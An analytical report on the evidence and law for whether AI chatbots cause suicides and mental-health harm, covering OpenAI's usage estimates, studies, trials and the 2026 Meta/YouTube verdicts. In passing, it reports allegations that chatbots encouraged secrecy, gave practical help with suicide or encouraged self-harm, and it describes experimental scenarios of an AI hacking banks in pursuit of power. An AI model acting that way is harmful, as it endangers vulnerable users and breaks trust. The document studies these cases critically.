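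A low threshold for entry makes sense at this stage. No court is known to have decided that a chatbot caused Pierre's, Sewell Setzer's or Adam Raine's death, so a database that required such findings would contain none of these cases. Researchers can later exclude weak cases, but they can't study cases that nobody recorded. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident reports, including spotting new risks, testing safeguards and pricing insurance. A few suspicious cases may be enough to spot a new risk, but an insurer needs to know how often the harm happens and how much of it the product causes.

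Near misses should be included for the same reason. Atherton and McGregor would include a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stopped just before the victim sent the money, but they usually exclude cases where the system's own safeguard contained the danger. This keeps the database manageable but leaves out many of the successes that researchers would need to measure how well safeguards work.

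The main objection to a low threshold for inclusion is that readers will mistake an entry for a finding that the chatbot caused the harm. A separate field for evidence of causation would reduce that risk more than repeating "allegedly" would. In Adam Raine's entry, the field could record that quoted messages show ChatGPT discussing suicide with him, that his parents allege it contributed to his death, that OpenAI denies this, and that no court has ruled. If a jury reaches a verdict, an editor could update that field without rewriting the rest of the entry.

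## OpenAI's count of suicidal conversations and what population data can show

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the rate implied about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI could estimate a rate because it knows how many people use ChatGPT and can search their conversations. The people who run incident databases cannot turn their counts into rates because they do not know how many people use chatbots.

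### How OpenAI arrived at 0.15%

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of suicidal thinking and asked outside clinicians to review its definitions. Its software then flagged conversations that seemed to match. The company calls this an initial analysis and warns that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods and users change.

Such conversations are hard to count mainly because they are rare. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It has so many users that wrongly flagging one in 2,000 of those who showed no such signs would add about 400,000 people to the count, a third of the 1.2 million. The software could also miss people who only hint at their plans. OpenAI's post gives no error rates for the estimate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the true number is higher or lower.

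The weekly figure also can't be converted into a yearly one. The total for a year would be 1.2 million if the same people wrote about suicide every week, and 62 million if they were different people each week.

### From disclosure to harm

OpenAI counted people whose messages to ChatGPT suggested suicidal plans or intent, regardless of what happened next. The total would include both a user who wrote about a plan to die and then phoned the crisis line ChatGPT recommended, and a user whom ChatGPT encouraged to go through with it. A safer chatbot could even raise the total if more people in distress came to trust it. To judge whether 0.15% is high, we would also need to know how many similar people make suicidal plans in an ordinary week without telling a chatbot.

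The headline of ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* is fair, except that it presents an estimate as a count. *More than a million people every week show suicidal intent* goes further, describing the estimate as a statement about how AI "can exacerbate mental health issues". The estimate would support that claim only if the conversations had worsened people's mental health.

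Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions" of people who show emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. OpenAI estimated that each group makes up 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, but said that its categories overlap, so the combined total could be between 1.2 million and 2.4 million.

In a test of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's updated GPT-5 model gave acceptable replies 91% of the time. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it says that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by 1.2 million therefore does not show that 108,000 people a week receive a bad reply. The company also reports that unsatisfactory replies in real conversations about suicide fell by an estimated 65%. Without the starting rate, we can't tell whether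 they fell from, say, 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

The 1.2 million figure soon went out of date, though *GenAI can contribute to suicidal desires* (2026), an opinion article by two professors in the Tampa Bay Times, still opened with it in July 2026. That month OpenAI said it had more than a billion active users, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By November ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, an OpenAI executive said in an interview covered by IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). At the old rate, 1.8 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning each week. The rate may have changed, however, and OpenAI gave no new one in its February 2026 mental health update. The company released its first report on teenagers' use in autumn 2026, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

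### How many users would die anyway

A base rate gives the number of deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect. About 720,000 people a year die by suicide worldwide, according to World Health Organization data cited by Fortune (2025). With a world population of about 8.2 billion, that is 8.8 deaths per 100,000 people. At that rate, a group of 1.2 billion people would have about 105,000 suicides a year, or 2,000 a week.

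ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population. Suicide rates differ by age and country, and few small children use chatbots. The table shows how much the answer depends on who the users are. Its middle three rows use invented rates of 6 per 100,000 for users under 25 and 14 per 100,000 for older users.

| Assumption about users | Deaths per 100,000 a year | Expected deaths a year | Expected deaths a week |
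|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate as the world | 8.8 | 105,000 | 2,000 |
| Three quarters are under 25 | 8 | 96,000 | 1,800 |
| Half are under 25 | 10 | 120,000 | 2,300 |
| One quarter are under 25 | 12 | 144,000 | 2,800 |
| Most live in countries with high rates | 15 | 180,000 | 3,500 |

Some of these people will have written to ChatGPT about suicide shortly before they died. If they were no more likely to do so than other users, only three a week would have done it (0.15% of 2,000). The real number must be far higher, because people close to suicide have much more reason to write about it.

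Nobody knows how much higher. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people said they used chatbots for their mental health. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls the rate at which people intend to ask chatbots for help with suicidal thoughts "unknown". If a quarter of the 2,000 wrote to ChatGPT about suicide in their last week, there would be 500 such chat logs a week, or 26,000 a year, even if the chatbot contributed to none of the deaths.

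Grieving families could find thousands of logs of suicidal conversations, so a log alone is very weak evidence that the chatbot caused a death. The Raines and other families also point to particular replies that encouraged secrecy or gave practical help with suicide.

The same arithmetic cannot show that chatbots are harmless. If they raised users' risk of suicide by 5%, the weekly total would rise from 2,000 to 2,100, which is 5,200 more deaths a year. But 2,100 is well inside the range in the table, so nobody could detect the increase by comparing deaths with the base rate.

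Comparing users who write about suicide with users who don't would be worse. In the example, 500 of the 1.8 million who wrote about it died within the week, or 28 per 100,000. The other 1,500 deaths were among the nearly 1.2 billion who didn't, or 0.125 per 100,000. The first group's risk is about 220 times the second's, even though the chatbot had no effect. The formula for the probability of causation would attribute more than 99% of the 500 deaths to the conversations. The comparison is extremely confounded because despair leads to both the conversations and the deaths.

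### Sam Altman's 1,500 a week

Sam Altman did a simpler version of this calculation in an interview with the commentator Tucker Carlson in September 2025, about six weeks before OpenAI published its estimate. He assumed that 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that 10% of them used ChatGPT, which gives 1,500 a week. His starting figure was reasonable, since the World Health Organization's figure works out at about 13,800 a week.

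Madhyamam's *OpenAI considers alerting authorities over suicidal users* shows that Altman took the 10% from ChatGPT's share of the world's population, not from data on the people who had died. He therefore assumed that its users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. His calculation would give 1,500 whether ChatGPT prevented suicides, caused them or did neither.

He also treated every ChatGPT user who died as someone who had talked to it about suicide. If only a quarter of them had, the number would be 375.

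Press reports made the estimate less accurate. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* repeated that as many as 1,500 people a week may discuss suicide with ChatGPT before taking their own lives, but its summary says that 1,500 "may be at risk". Madhyamam left out the deaths and gave 1,500 as the most users who might discuss suicide with ChatGPT in a week. OpenAI later estimated that 800 times as many users do so.

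Altman told Carlson, "We probably didn't save their lives." That is true of anyone who died. His calculation leaves out the people who wrote to ChatGPT about suicide and survived, and anyone ChatGPT saved would be among them.

Some people confide in a chatbot and nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. The chatbot deprived her of a chance of help only if she would otherwise have told one of them. Even if she would have told no one, a chatbot that alerted someone might still have saved her.

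### Danish psychiatric records

Health records have an advantage over news stories because doctors write them before anyone files a lawsuit or calls a reporter. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with a regional psychiatric service between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings in more than 10 million clinical notes, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

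The researchers judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Eleven of these cases involved delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of all those in the records, but that is not the rate of harm. Nobody routinely asked patients about chatbots, so the doctors recorded only what came up, and worrying conversations were probably more likely to come up than ordinary ones. The researchers also used a broad definition that included patients who asked a chatbot about suicide methods, whether or not the answer changed what they did. Since every patient in the study had needed psychiatric care, a worsening illness could explain both the heavy chatbot use and the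 symptoms.

The researchers acknowledged that they did not know what would have happened without the chatbots, and that the notes were therefore not evidence of a causal effect. Aarhus University's press release, *New research*, repeats the warning and quotes the lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, describing the study's findings as "only the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many harmful conversations never reached the records, but many helpful ones would have gone unrecorded too, so the search cannot show which kind is more common.

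Østergaard attributed part of the rise in such notes to growing awareness among staff. He still considered the evidence strong enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. That is sensible as advice to patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, because a doctor can recommend caution before anyone has measured an effect.

The OECD monitor's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) makes a much stronger claim than the Danish study it describes. It states that the use of chatbots "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides", but the Danish researchers reported six patients with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and no suicides.

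### Surveys and national trends

Surveys reach people who never see a psychiatrist. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports on 20,847 people, of whom 10.3% used generative AI every day. The daily users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression, which means less than 30% greater risk. If 20% of the other respondents were depressed, about 24.5% of the daily users would be.

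The survey measured AI use and depression at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Depressed people may spend more time with chatbots because they sleep badly, have lost a job or have no one else to talk to. There is good evidence that distress leads people to chatbots. Most children in a survey covered by NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) said they used chatbots when stressed, lonely or anxious, as well as for homework. Gotkine's *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (2026) reports that almost one in five adolescents use them for that purpose.

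Following the same people over time helps show whether distress or AI use came first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a large study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. That supports the view that distress comes first, though it does not rule out an effect in the other direction. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to lower well-being through less contact with other people. But something else, such as a breakup or an illness, might have reduced both.

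The same review cites a more alarming survey of 3,466 American adolescents, in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These answers are a strong reason to examine the products. But they depend on what each respondent remembers and counts as encouragement, which might include a role-play or a clumsy reply. The percentages also do not show how many respondents were already thinking about suicide or self-harm, or how many acted on what they read.

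National suicide statistics don't depend on people's memories, but they combine the effect of chatbots with everything else that affects suicide rates. The professors in the Tampa Bay Times note that rates in the Americas had been rising for more than a generation. A rise or fall since 2022 would therefore be poor evidence of how chatbots affect suicide rates.

A real effect could also be too small to see in national figures. In a country with 50,000 suicides a year, a third of them among chatbot users, there would be about 830 more deaths if chatbots raised the users' risk by 5%, an increase of 1.7% in the national total. An economic downturn, a change in gun sales or a new way of recording deaths could easily produce a change of that size.

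The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem. It also noted a lack of systematic studies, so its conclusion reflects the state of research more than the safety of chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, likewise describes the link between problematic use and mental health symptoms as a correlation.

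A case-control study would be a better use of records like the Danish ones. Researchers would compare people who died by suicide with living patients of the same age, diagnosis and history of suicidal thoughts, and find out how each group had used chatbots beforehand. If 36% of those who died and 30% of the others had used one heavily, the odds of heavy use would be about 1.3 times as high among those who died. Matching would remove much of the confounding but not all, because people can deteriorate in ways that no earlier record shows.

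### What the randomized trials measured

Randomized trials can avoid confounding. The best known on well-being is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

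On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they also spent less time with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the study had no non-users to compare them with, and the researchers point out that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less. However, the researchers did not randomly assign how long each person chatted. They accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but could not rule out that someone who became lonelier in the second week then turned to ChatGPT more.

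The comparisons between groups are better evidence. People who used a voice chatbot were a little less lonely than those who typed, and people assigned personal topics were a little lonelier than those who chose freely, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. These comparisons have a weakness too, because the researchers adjusted for how long people chatted, which the type of chatbot had affected. People chatted for 4.35 minutes a day by text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can reintroduce the bias that randomization removes.

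Smaller trials have included people who did not use a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

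*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a seven-day study, found that people who had just talked to a chatbot were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. The researchers analyzed only those who completed all seven days, which could exaggerate the benefit if people whom the chatbot annoyed were more likely to drop out. Feeling less lonely right after a conversation is also a modest result. The feeling might last, or it might make a person less likely to call a friend that evening.

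### Lives saved and lives lost

Evidence that chatbots prevent suicide is about as weak as evidence that they cause it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarizes the most quoted finding, which comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, wrote without being asked that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

The thirty know their own state of mind better than any relative could, and because the survey didn't ask about suicide directly, other users may have had the same experience without mentioning it. But suicidal thoughts often pass, so some of the thirty might have recovered without Replika. The survey also could not reach anyone who had died, and people the app had upset were less likely to still be using it. Multiplying 3% by ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users and concluding that it has helped 36 million people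 would be as much of an overclaim as counting every disclosure as a harm.

If chatbots prevent some suicides and cause others, the two effects can cancel out. Suppose that 2,000 users a week would die by suicide without chatbots, and that chatbots prevent 200 of those deaths but cause 150 others, so the total falls to 1,950. Population data would show a small benefit or, more likely, no detectable effect. Yet 150 families a week would be right to say that their relative would have lived without chatbots, and a company could not rebut them by citing the total. Still, no single family's case would show that chatbots do more harm than good.

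### Why these trials cannot count deaths

None of the trials could have detected an effect on suicide. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the companion paper to the OpenAI and MIT study, lists loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and problematic use as its main outcomes. It does not include suicidal thoughts, which are much easier to study than suicides because they are far more common.

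The small number of participants is an even greater obstacle. At a rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of suicides among 981 people over 28 days is 0.0075. Researchers would have to repeat the trial about 130 times to expect one suicide. Even if ChatGPT doubled the risk, a trial of this size would almost certainly record no suicides.

A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase would need to follow about 4.3 million people in each of two groups for a year. To detect a doubling, it would need about 235,000 in each.

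Only a company with hundreds of millions of users could run a study that large. It could ethically compare two safeguards when clinicians disagree about which is better, such as ending a conversation about suicide or continuing it while urging the user to call someone, but it could not give anyone a chatbot it believed to be dangerous. The trial could be smaller if it included only adults who had recently written about suicide. If one in 1,000 of them died within a year, about 430,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a 20% difference. If OpenAI's old rate still holds, 1.8 million users now write to ChatGPT about suicide every week.

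OpenAI would have difficulty getting users' consent and matching accounts to death records, and it would need to do both. It could learn something sooner by asking people a week later whether they were still thinking about suicide and whether they had told anyone. Such a trial would compare one version of ChatGPT with a potentially safer one, which is also the comparison a negligence claim requires.

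## How juries and statutes divide responsibility

No jury is known to have decided whether a chatbot caused a death. The nearest precedent is a Los Angeles trial over social media, which ended on 25 March 2026 with a finding that Meta and Google had negligently harmed a young woman through Instagram and YouTube. The California state court used the substantial-factor test, which also applies to the coordinated suits against OpenAI.

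### The first social media addiction trial

The plaintiff, known as K.G.M. in court papers and as Kaley to her lawyers, was 20. *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed the apps for problems including depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance). She had also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial.

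A federal law, Section 230, generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the resulting jury instructions, which allowed jurors to hold the companies liable for the design or operation of their platforms but not for showing or recommending other people's content. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on features such as endless feeds and videos that play automatically. To judge the harm those features caused, jurors had to imagine Instagram with the same posts but without the features, which is harder than imagining a childhood without Instagram. Families suing over chatbots may avoid this difficulty because a chatbot writes its own replies.

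The evidence on general causation came from experts. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl cites one expert, Bagot, who concluded that some of YouTube's design features could cause the kind of harm Kaley alleged. The evidence on specific causation came largely from Kaley. She testified that she withdrew from friends and family, compared herself with others online and ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. She could describe how the apps made her feel but, like the Belgian widow, could not observe what would have happened without them.

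The companies had a rival explanation. Kaley's medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The therapist's omission is weak evidence against the apps' role, since a therapist can miss such a thing, as Sewell Setzer's allegedly did. The abuse is much stronger evidence because it could have caused her depression by itself. But it could also have made her more vulnerable to the apps, in which case both contributed.

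YouTube also argued that she had hardly used Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, which her lawyers had complained about. According to its data, she had watched Shorts for an average of about one minute a day since the feature launched in 2020, or roughly 30 hours over five years. The figure does not cover autoplay on ordinary videos, which she also blamed.

On the claim about warnings, the companies argued that no warning would have changed Kaley's behavior (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Her mother testified that she learned of the dangers from a television program and "would have never given K.G.M. a phone" had she known earlier. Hindsight may have influenced that answer, but a warning could have led her mother to act even if Kaley would have ignored it.

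### What the jurors had to answer

Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) listed seven questions about Meta for the jury. The first two were whether Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to Kaley. The next four were whether Meta knew or should have known of a danger to minors, whether it should have known that users would not realize the danger, whether its warnings were inadequate, and whether a reasonable company would have warned. The last was whether the failure to warn was a substantial factor in her harm. After deliberating for more than 40 hours over nine days, the jury answered yes to all seven and found YouTube negligent too.

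Waughn (2026) notes in *Meta and Google verdict offers roadmap for future liability claims* that jurors did not have to choose between the apps and Kaley's surroundings, because a substantial factor need not be the only cause. Meta responded to the verdict by saying that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", which does not rebut a finding that its app was one contributor.

A second *Verdict Form* required the jury to state the amount of Kaley's damages and each company's "percentage of responsibility". Good Morning America reported that the jury assigned 70% to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The jury also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed it to add punitive damages. The amounts below come from Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

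| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Amount owed | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

Half of the widely reported $6 million is therefore punishment ("We wanted them to feel it," one juror told reporters) and does not measure Kaley's harm.

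Some accounts of the verdict overstated its scope. As SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out, the product liability claims never reached the jury, because the court had determined that social media platforms are not products. Michigan Public nevertheless called the verdict the first time a jury had found that social media apps should be treated as defective products. Calvert writes that the jury found that the content Kaley saw was not what harmed her, but the verdict form had no question about that. Jurors could have believed that the posts harmed her too and still answered yes about the design.

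### What the 70% and 30% measured

The form had lines only for Meta and YouTube, and their percentages had to total 100%. It had no lines for Kaley, her mother, whoever abused her at home, Snap or TikTok. The percentages therefore show only how the jury divided responsibility between the two companies.

The jury's 70% for Meta is a share of the two companies' combined responsibility, so it is overclaiming to report that the jury held Instagram responsible for 70% of Kaley's depression. Suppose the jurors thought Meta deserved 14% of the responsibility for everything that went wrong in her life, YouTube 6%, and other people 80%. They would have filled in the form the same way, because 14 is 70% of the companies' combined 20. The $3 million doesn't show the companies' share of the total either. The jurors may have tried to compensate her only for the harm the apps added, or for all of her suffering,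 and the form recorded a single sum.

Kuhl refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Kaley "was harmed by the design features of Instagram, regardless of any of the content", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). A California judge can overturn a verdict only if the evidence could not support it, so letting it stand does not mean she agrees with it. On a request for a new trial, the judge may weigh the evidence herself, so Kuhl's refusal to order one is slightly better evidence that Kaley's case was strong.

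Both companies appealed in July, according to *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026). The appeals will likely center on Section 230 and free speech. If the companies win on those grounds, the verdict will be overturned, but no court will have found that the apps did Kaley no harm.

The trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to help the parties to thousands of similar suits estimate what theirs are worth. But one person's verdict can establish little about another's injuries, as the next plaintiff's case shows. Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026) reports that R.K.C., a minor from Florida, dropped his claims against Meta in July without payment, days before jury selection. Meta contended that he had opened his accounts about six months before suing and averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram.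 If so, he would have had trouble proving that Instagram caused his injuries, regardless of how it affected Kaley. He had already settled with the other companies, so dropping the case may also have been tactical.

### Dividing an award in California

Kaley's jury assigned her no fault. If a jury assigns fault to a plaintiff, California reduces the award by the plaintiff's percentage of fault. This rule, called comparative fault, never bars the claim, even if the plaintiff is 90% at fault.

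The state then holds defendants jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, which means the plaintiff can collect all of the defendants' shares from any one of them. For pain, grief and other noneconomic losses, each defendant pays only its own percentage.

In a hypothetical case, a teenager follows a chatbot's dangerous advice and is badly injured. Jurors assign 30% of the fault to the company for a weak safeguard, 20% to a parent who ignored an alert, and 50% to the teenager for deliberately bypassing the safeguard. They value the economic losses at $1 million and the pain and suffering at $2 million.

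| | Fault | Share of economic losses | Share of pain and suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 30% | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Parent | 20% | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Teenager | 50% | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

The teenager bears the amounts in the last row. If the parent can pay, the company owes $900,000. If the parent has no money, the company must also cover the parent's $200,000 share of the economic losses, for a total of $1.1 million, or 37% of the total loss. The parent's $400,000 share of the damages for pain and suffering goes unpaid.

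The company's percentage also depends on who is listed on the verdict form. If the parent were left off and the jurors kept the same 30-to-50 ratio between the company and the teenager, the company's share for the same conduct would rise to 37.5%. California lets jurors assign fault to people who haven't been sued, but the defendant must prove that those people were at fault. A company may prefer not to try, since jurors can resent an attack on a grieving parent.

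The jurors' 30% reflects how badly they think the company behaved compared with the others, and none of these percentages measures causation. Suppose the teenager would have escaped injury if the safeguard had held, if the parent had responded to the alert, or if the teenager had accepted the chatbot's first refusal. Each failure was then a but-for cause of the whole injury, and the causal shares need not add up to 100%, as with the illness and the chatbot in the earlier example of a deluded man. If the jurors learned that the parent had been in hospital and could not have seen the alert, they would assign the parent no fault and the company more, but the safeguard's failure would have contributed exactly what it did before.

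Jurors decide whether the company made a difference before they assign percentages, so 30% does not mean a 30% chance that it did. On Kaley's form, they could give a company a percentage only if they had already found that its negligence or failure to warn was a substantial factor.

In a wrongful-death suit, the fault of the person who died reduces what the relatives receive. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT could therefore reduce his parents' award without defeating their claim.

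### Who people think caused it

Jurors bring their own intuitions about cause to these questions. In the first of Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking experiments, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. A second experiment varied how autonomous the AI was.

| Who decided what | AI's causal score | User's causal score |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 |
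| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 |

The choice of harmful means accounted for most of the difference in the ratings. Also giving the AI its own goal of gaining power did not significantly change them. In the first experiment, 26% of participants' explanations for their answers mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy, and 18% mentioned a broken norm.

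In further experiments, when the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking, participants rated the person as more of a cause, even when the person did just what the AI had done in the original version. When the researchers added the AI's developer to the story, participants rated the developer as highly causal too, and gave the user, but not the AI, a lower rating.

Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so the scores can total more than 100, as 80 and 42 do. A verdict form would require shares that total 100%, which would turn these scores into about 66% and 34%. It would also have no line for the AI, which cannot be sued. Jurors who saw the chatbot as the main cause would have to decide how much of its role to attribute to the company. The result for the developer suggests that evidence about a company's design decisions could reduce the responsibility assigned to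 the user, which would help families.

The experiments apply only partly to suicide cases. In the main story the AI hacks the banks itself, whereas a person who dies by suicide carries out the final act. The reversed version, in which an AI instructs a person, is closer, and its result favors the company. But a healthy adult who agrees to rob a bank has chosen more freely than a 16-year-old in a suicidal crisis, and participants seemed to care a lot about free choice. Participants also made their judgments alone, while jurors deliberate together. The experiments are better evidence of what influences people's judgments than of the percentages a jury would assign.

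### Laws that change what a plaintiff must prove

If people blame an AI for what it chooses to do, a company has a reason to emphasize how independently its product acted. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada came close to this defense when it argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a passenger.

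Under AB 316, plaintiffs must still prove causation, and a defendant can present evidence that its product made no difference, that the harm was unforeseeable or that other people were at fault. OpenAI can therefore argue that Adam Raine would have died even if he had not used ChatGPT, though it cannot use the defense that ChatGPT acted autonomously.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must normally prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive lets courts presume some of this in certain circumstances:

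| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered it to produce | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

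A family whose relative died by suicide after using a chatbot could use the second presumption if it proved that the chatbot was defective because it encouraged suicidal users to die. The family would still have to persuade the court that suicide is typical of that defect. The third presumption probably matters most in countries where judges must ordinarily be firmly convinced of causation. In California, where a plaintiff only has to show that causation is more likely than not, a similar rule would change less.

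The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with medical records showing that the person had decided to die before he opened the app. The presumptions thus determine who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If a family wins because the company could not disprove causation, the judgment is not strong evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

The directive also treats other people's conduct differently than California does. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce a company's liability to the victim, though a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was at fault. Under these rules, in a case like Suzanne Adams's, the son's part in killing his mother would not reduce what a company owed for a defect that also caused her death.

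### Why attorneys general can avoid the question

A state can sue a company for deceiving the public without proving that the deception injured any particular person. It generally has to show that the company made a statement likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them. The complaints that state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026 rely on such claims, so the states do not have to prove what caused any one death.

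On 24 March 2026, the day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* reports that the jury deliberated for less than a day and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. That works out at 75,000 violations. The total is 125 times Kaley's compensation, but it was based on the number of violations, while hers was for one person's injuries.

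In a separate federal case, states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of publicly promoting a feature that nudged children to close the app, although few teenagers used it. A court could decide whether that was misleading by comparing the public statements with Meta's usage figures, without any child's medical records. The exact wording matters, however. In *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion* (2026), the federal court declined to rule on particular statements because neither side had identified them, and told the states to identify them before trial. In August, Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement, subject to the judge's approval, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026).

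A chatbot company could face a similar claim if it advertised its safeguards as reliable for teenagers while its own tests showed they weakened in long conversations. To prove the claim, the state would need the advertisements and the test results, but not Adam Raine's chat log. A win for the state would therefore be poor evidence that the chatbot caused his death, because the company would have misled parents even if no child had been harmed.

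Causation matters again when a state asks for more than a penalty for deception. New Mexico also claimed that Meta had created a public nuisance and asked for money to address the resulting harm. To decide how much Meta should pay to address that harm, a court has to estimate how much of it Meta caused.
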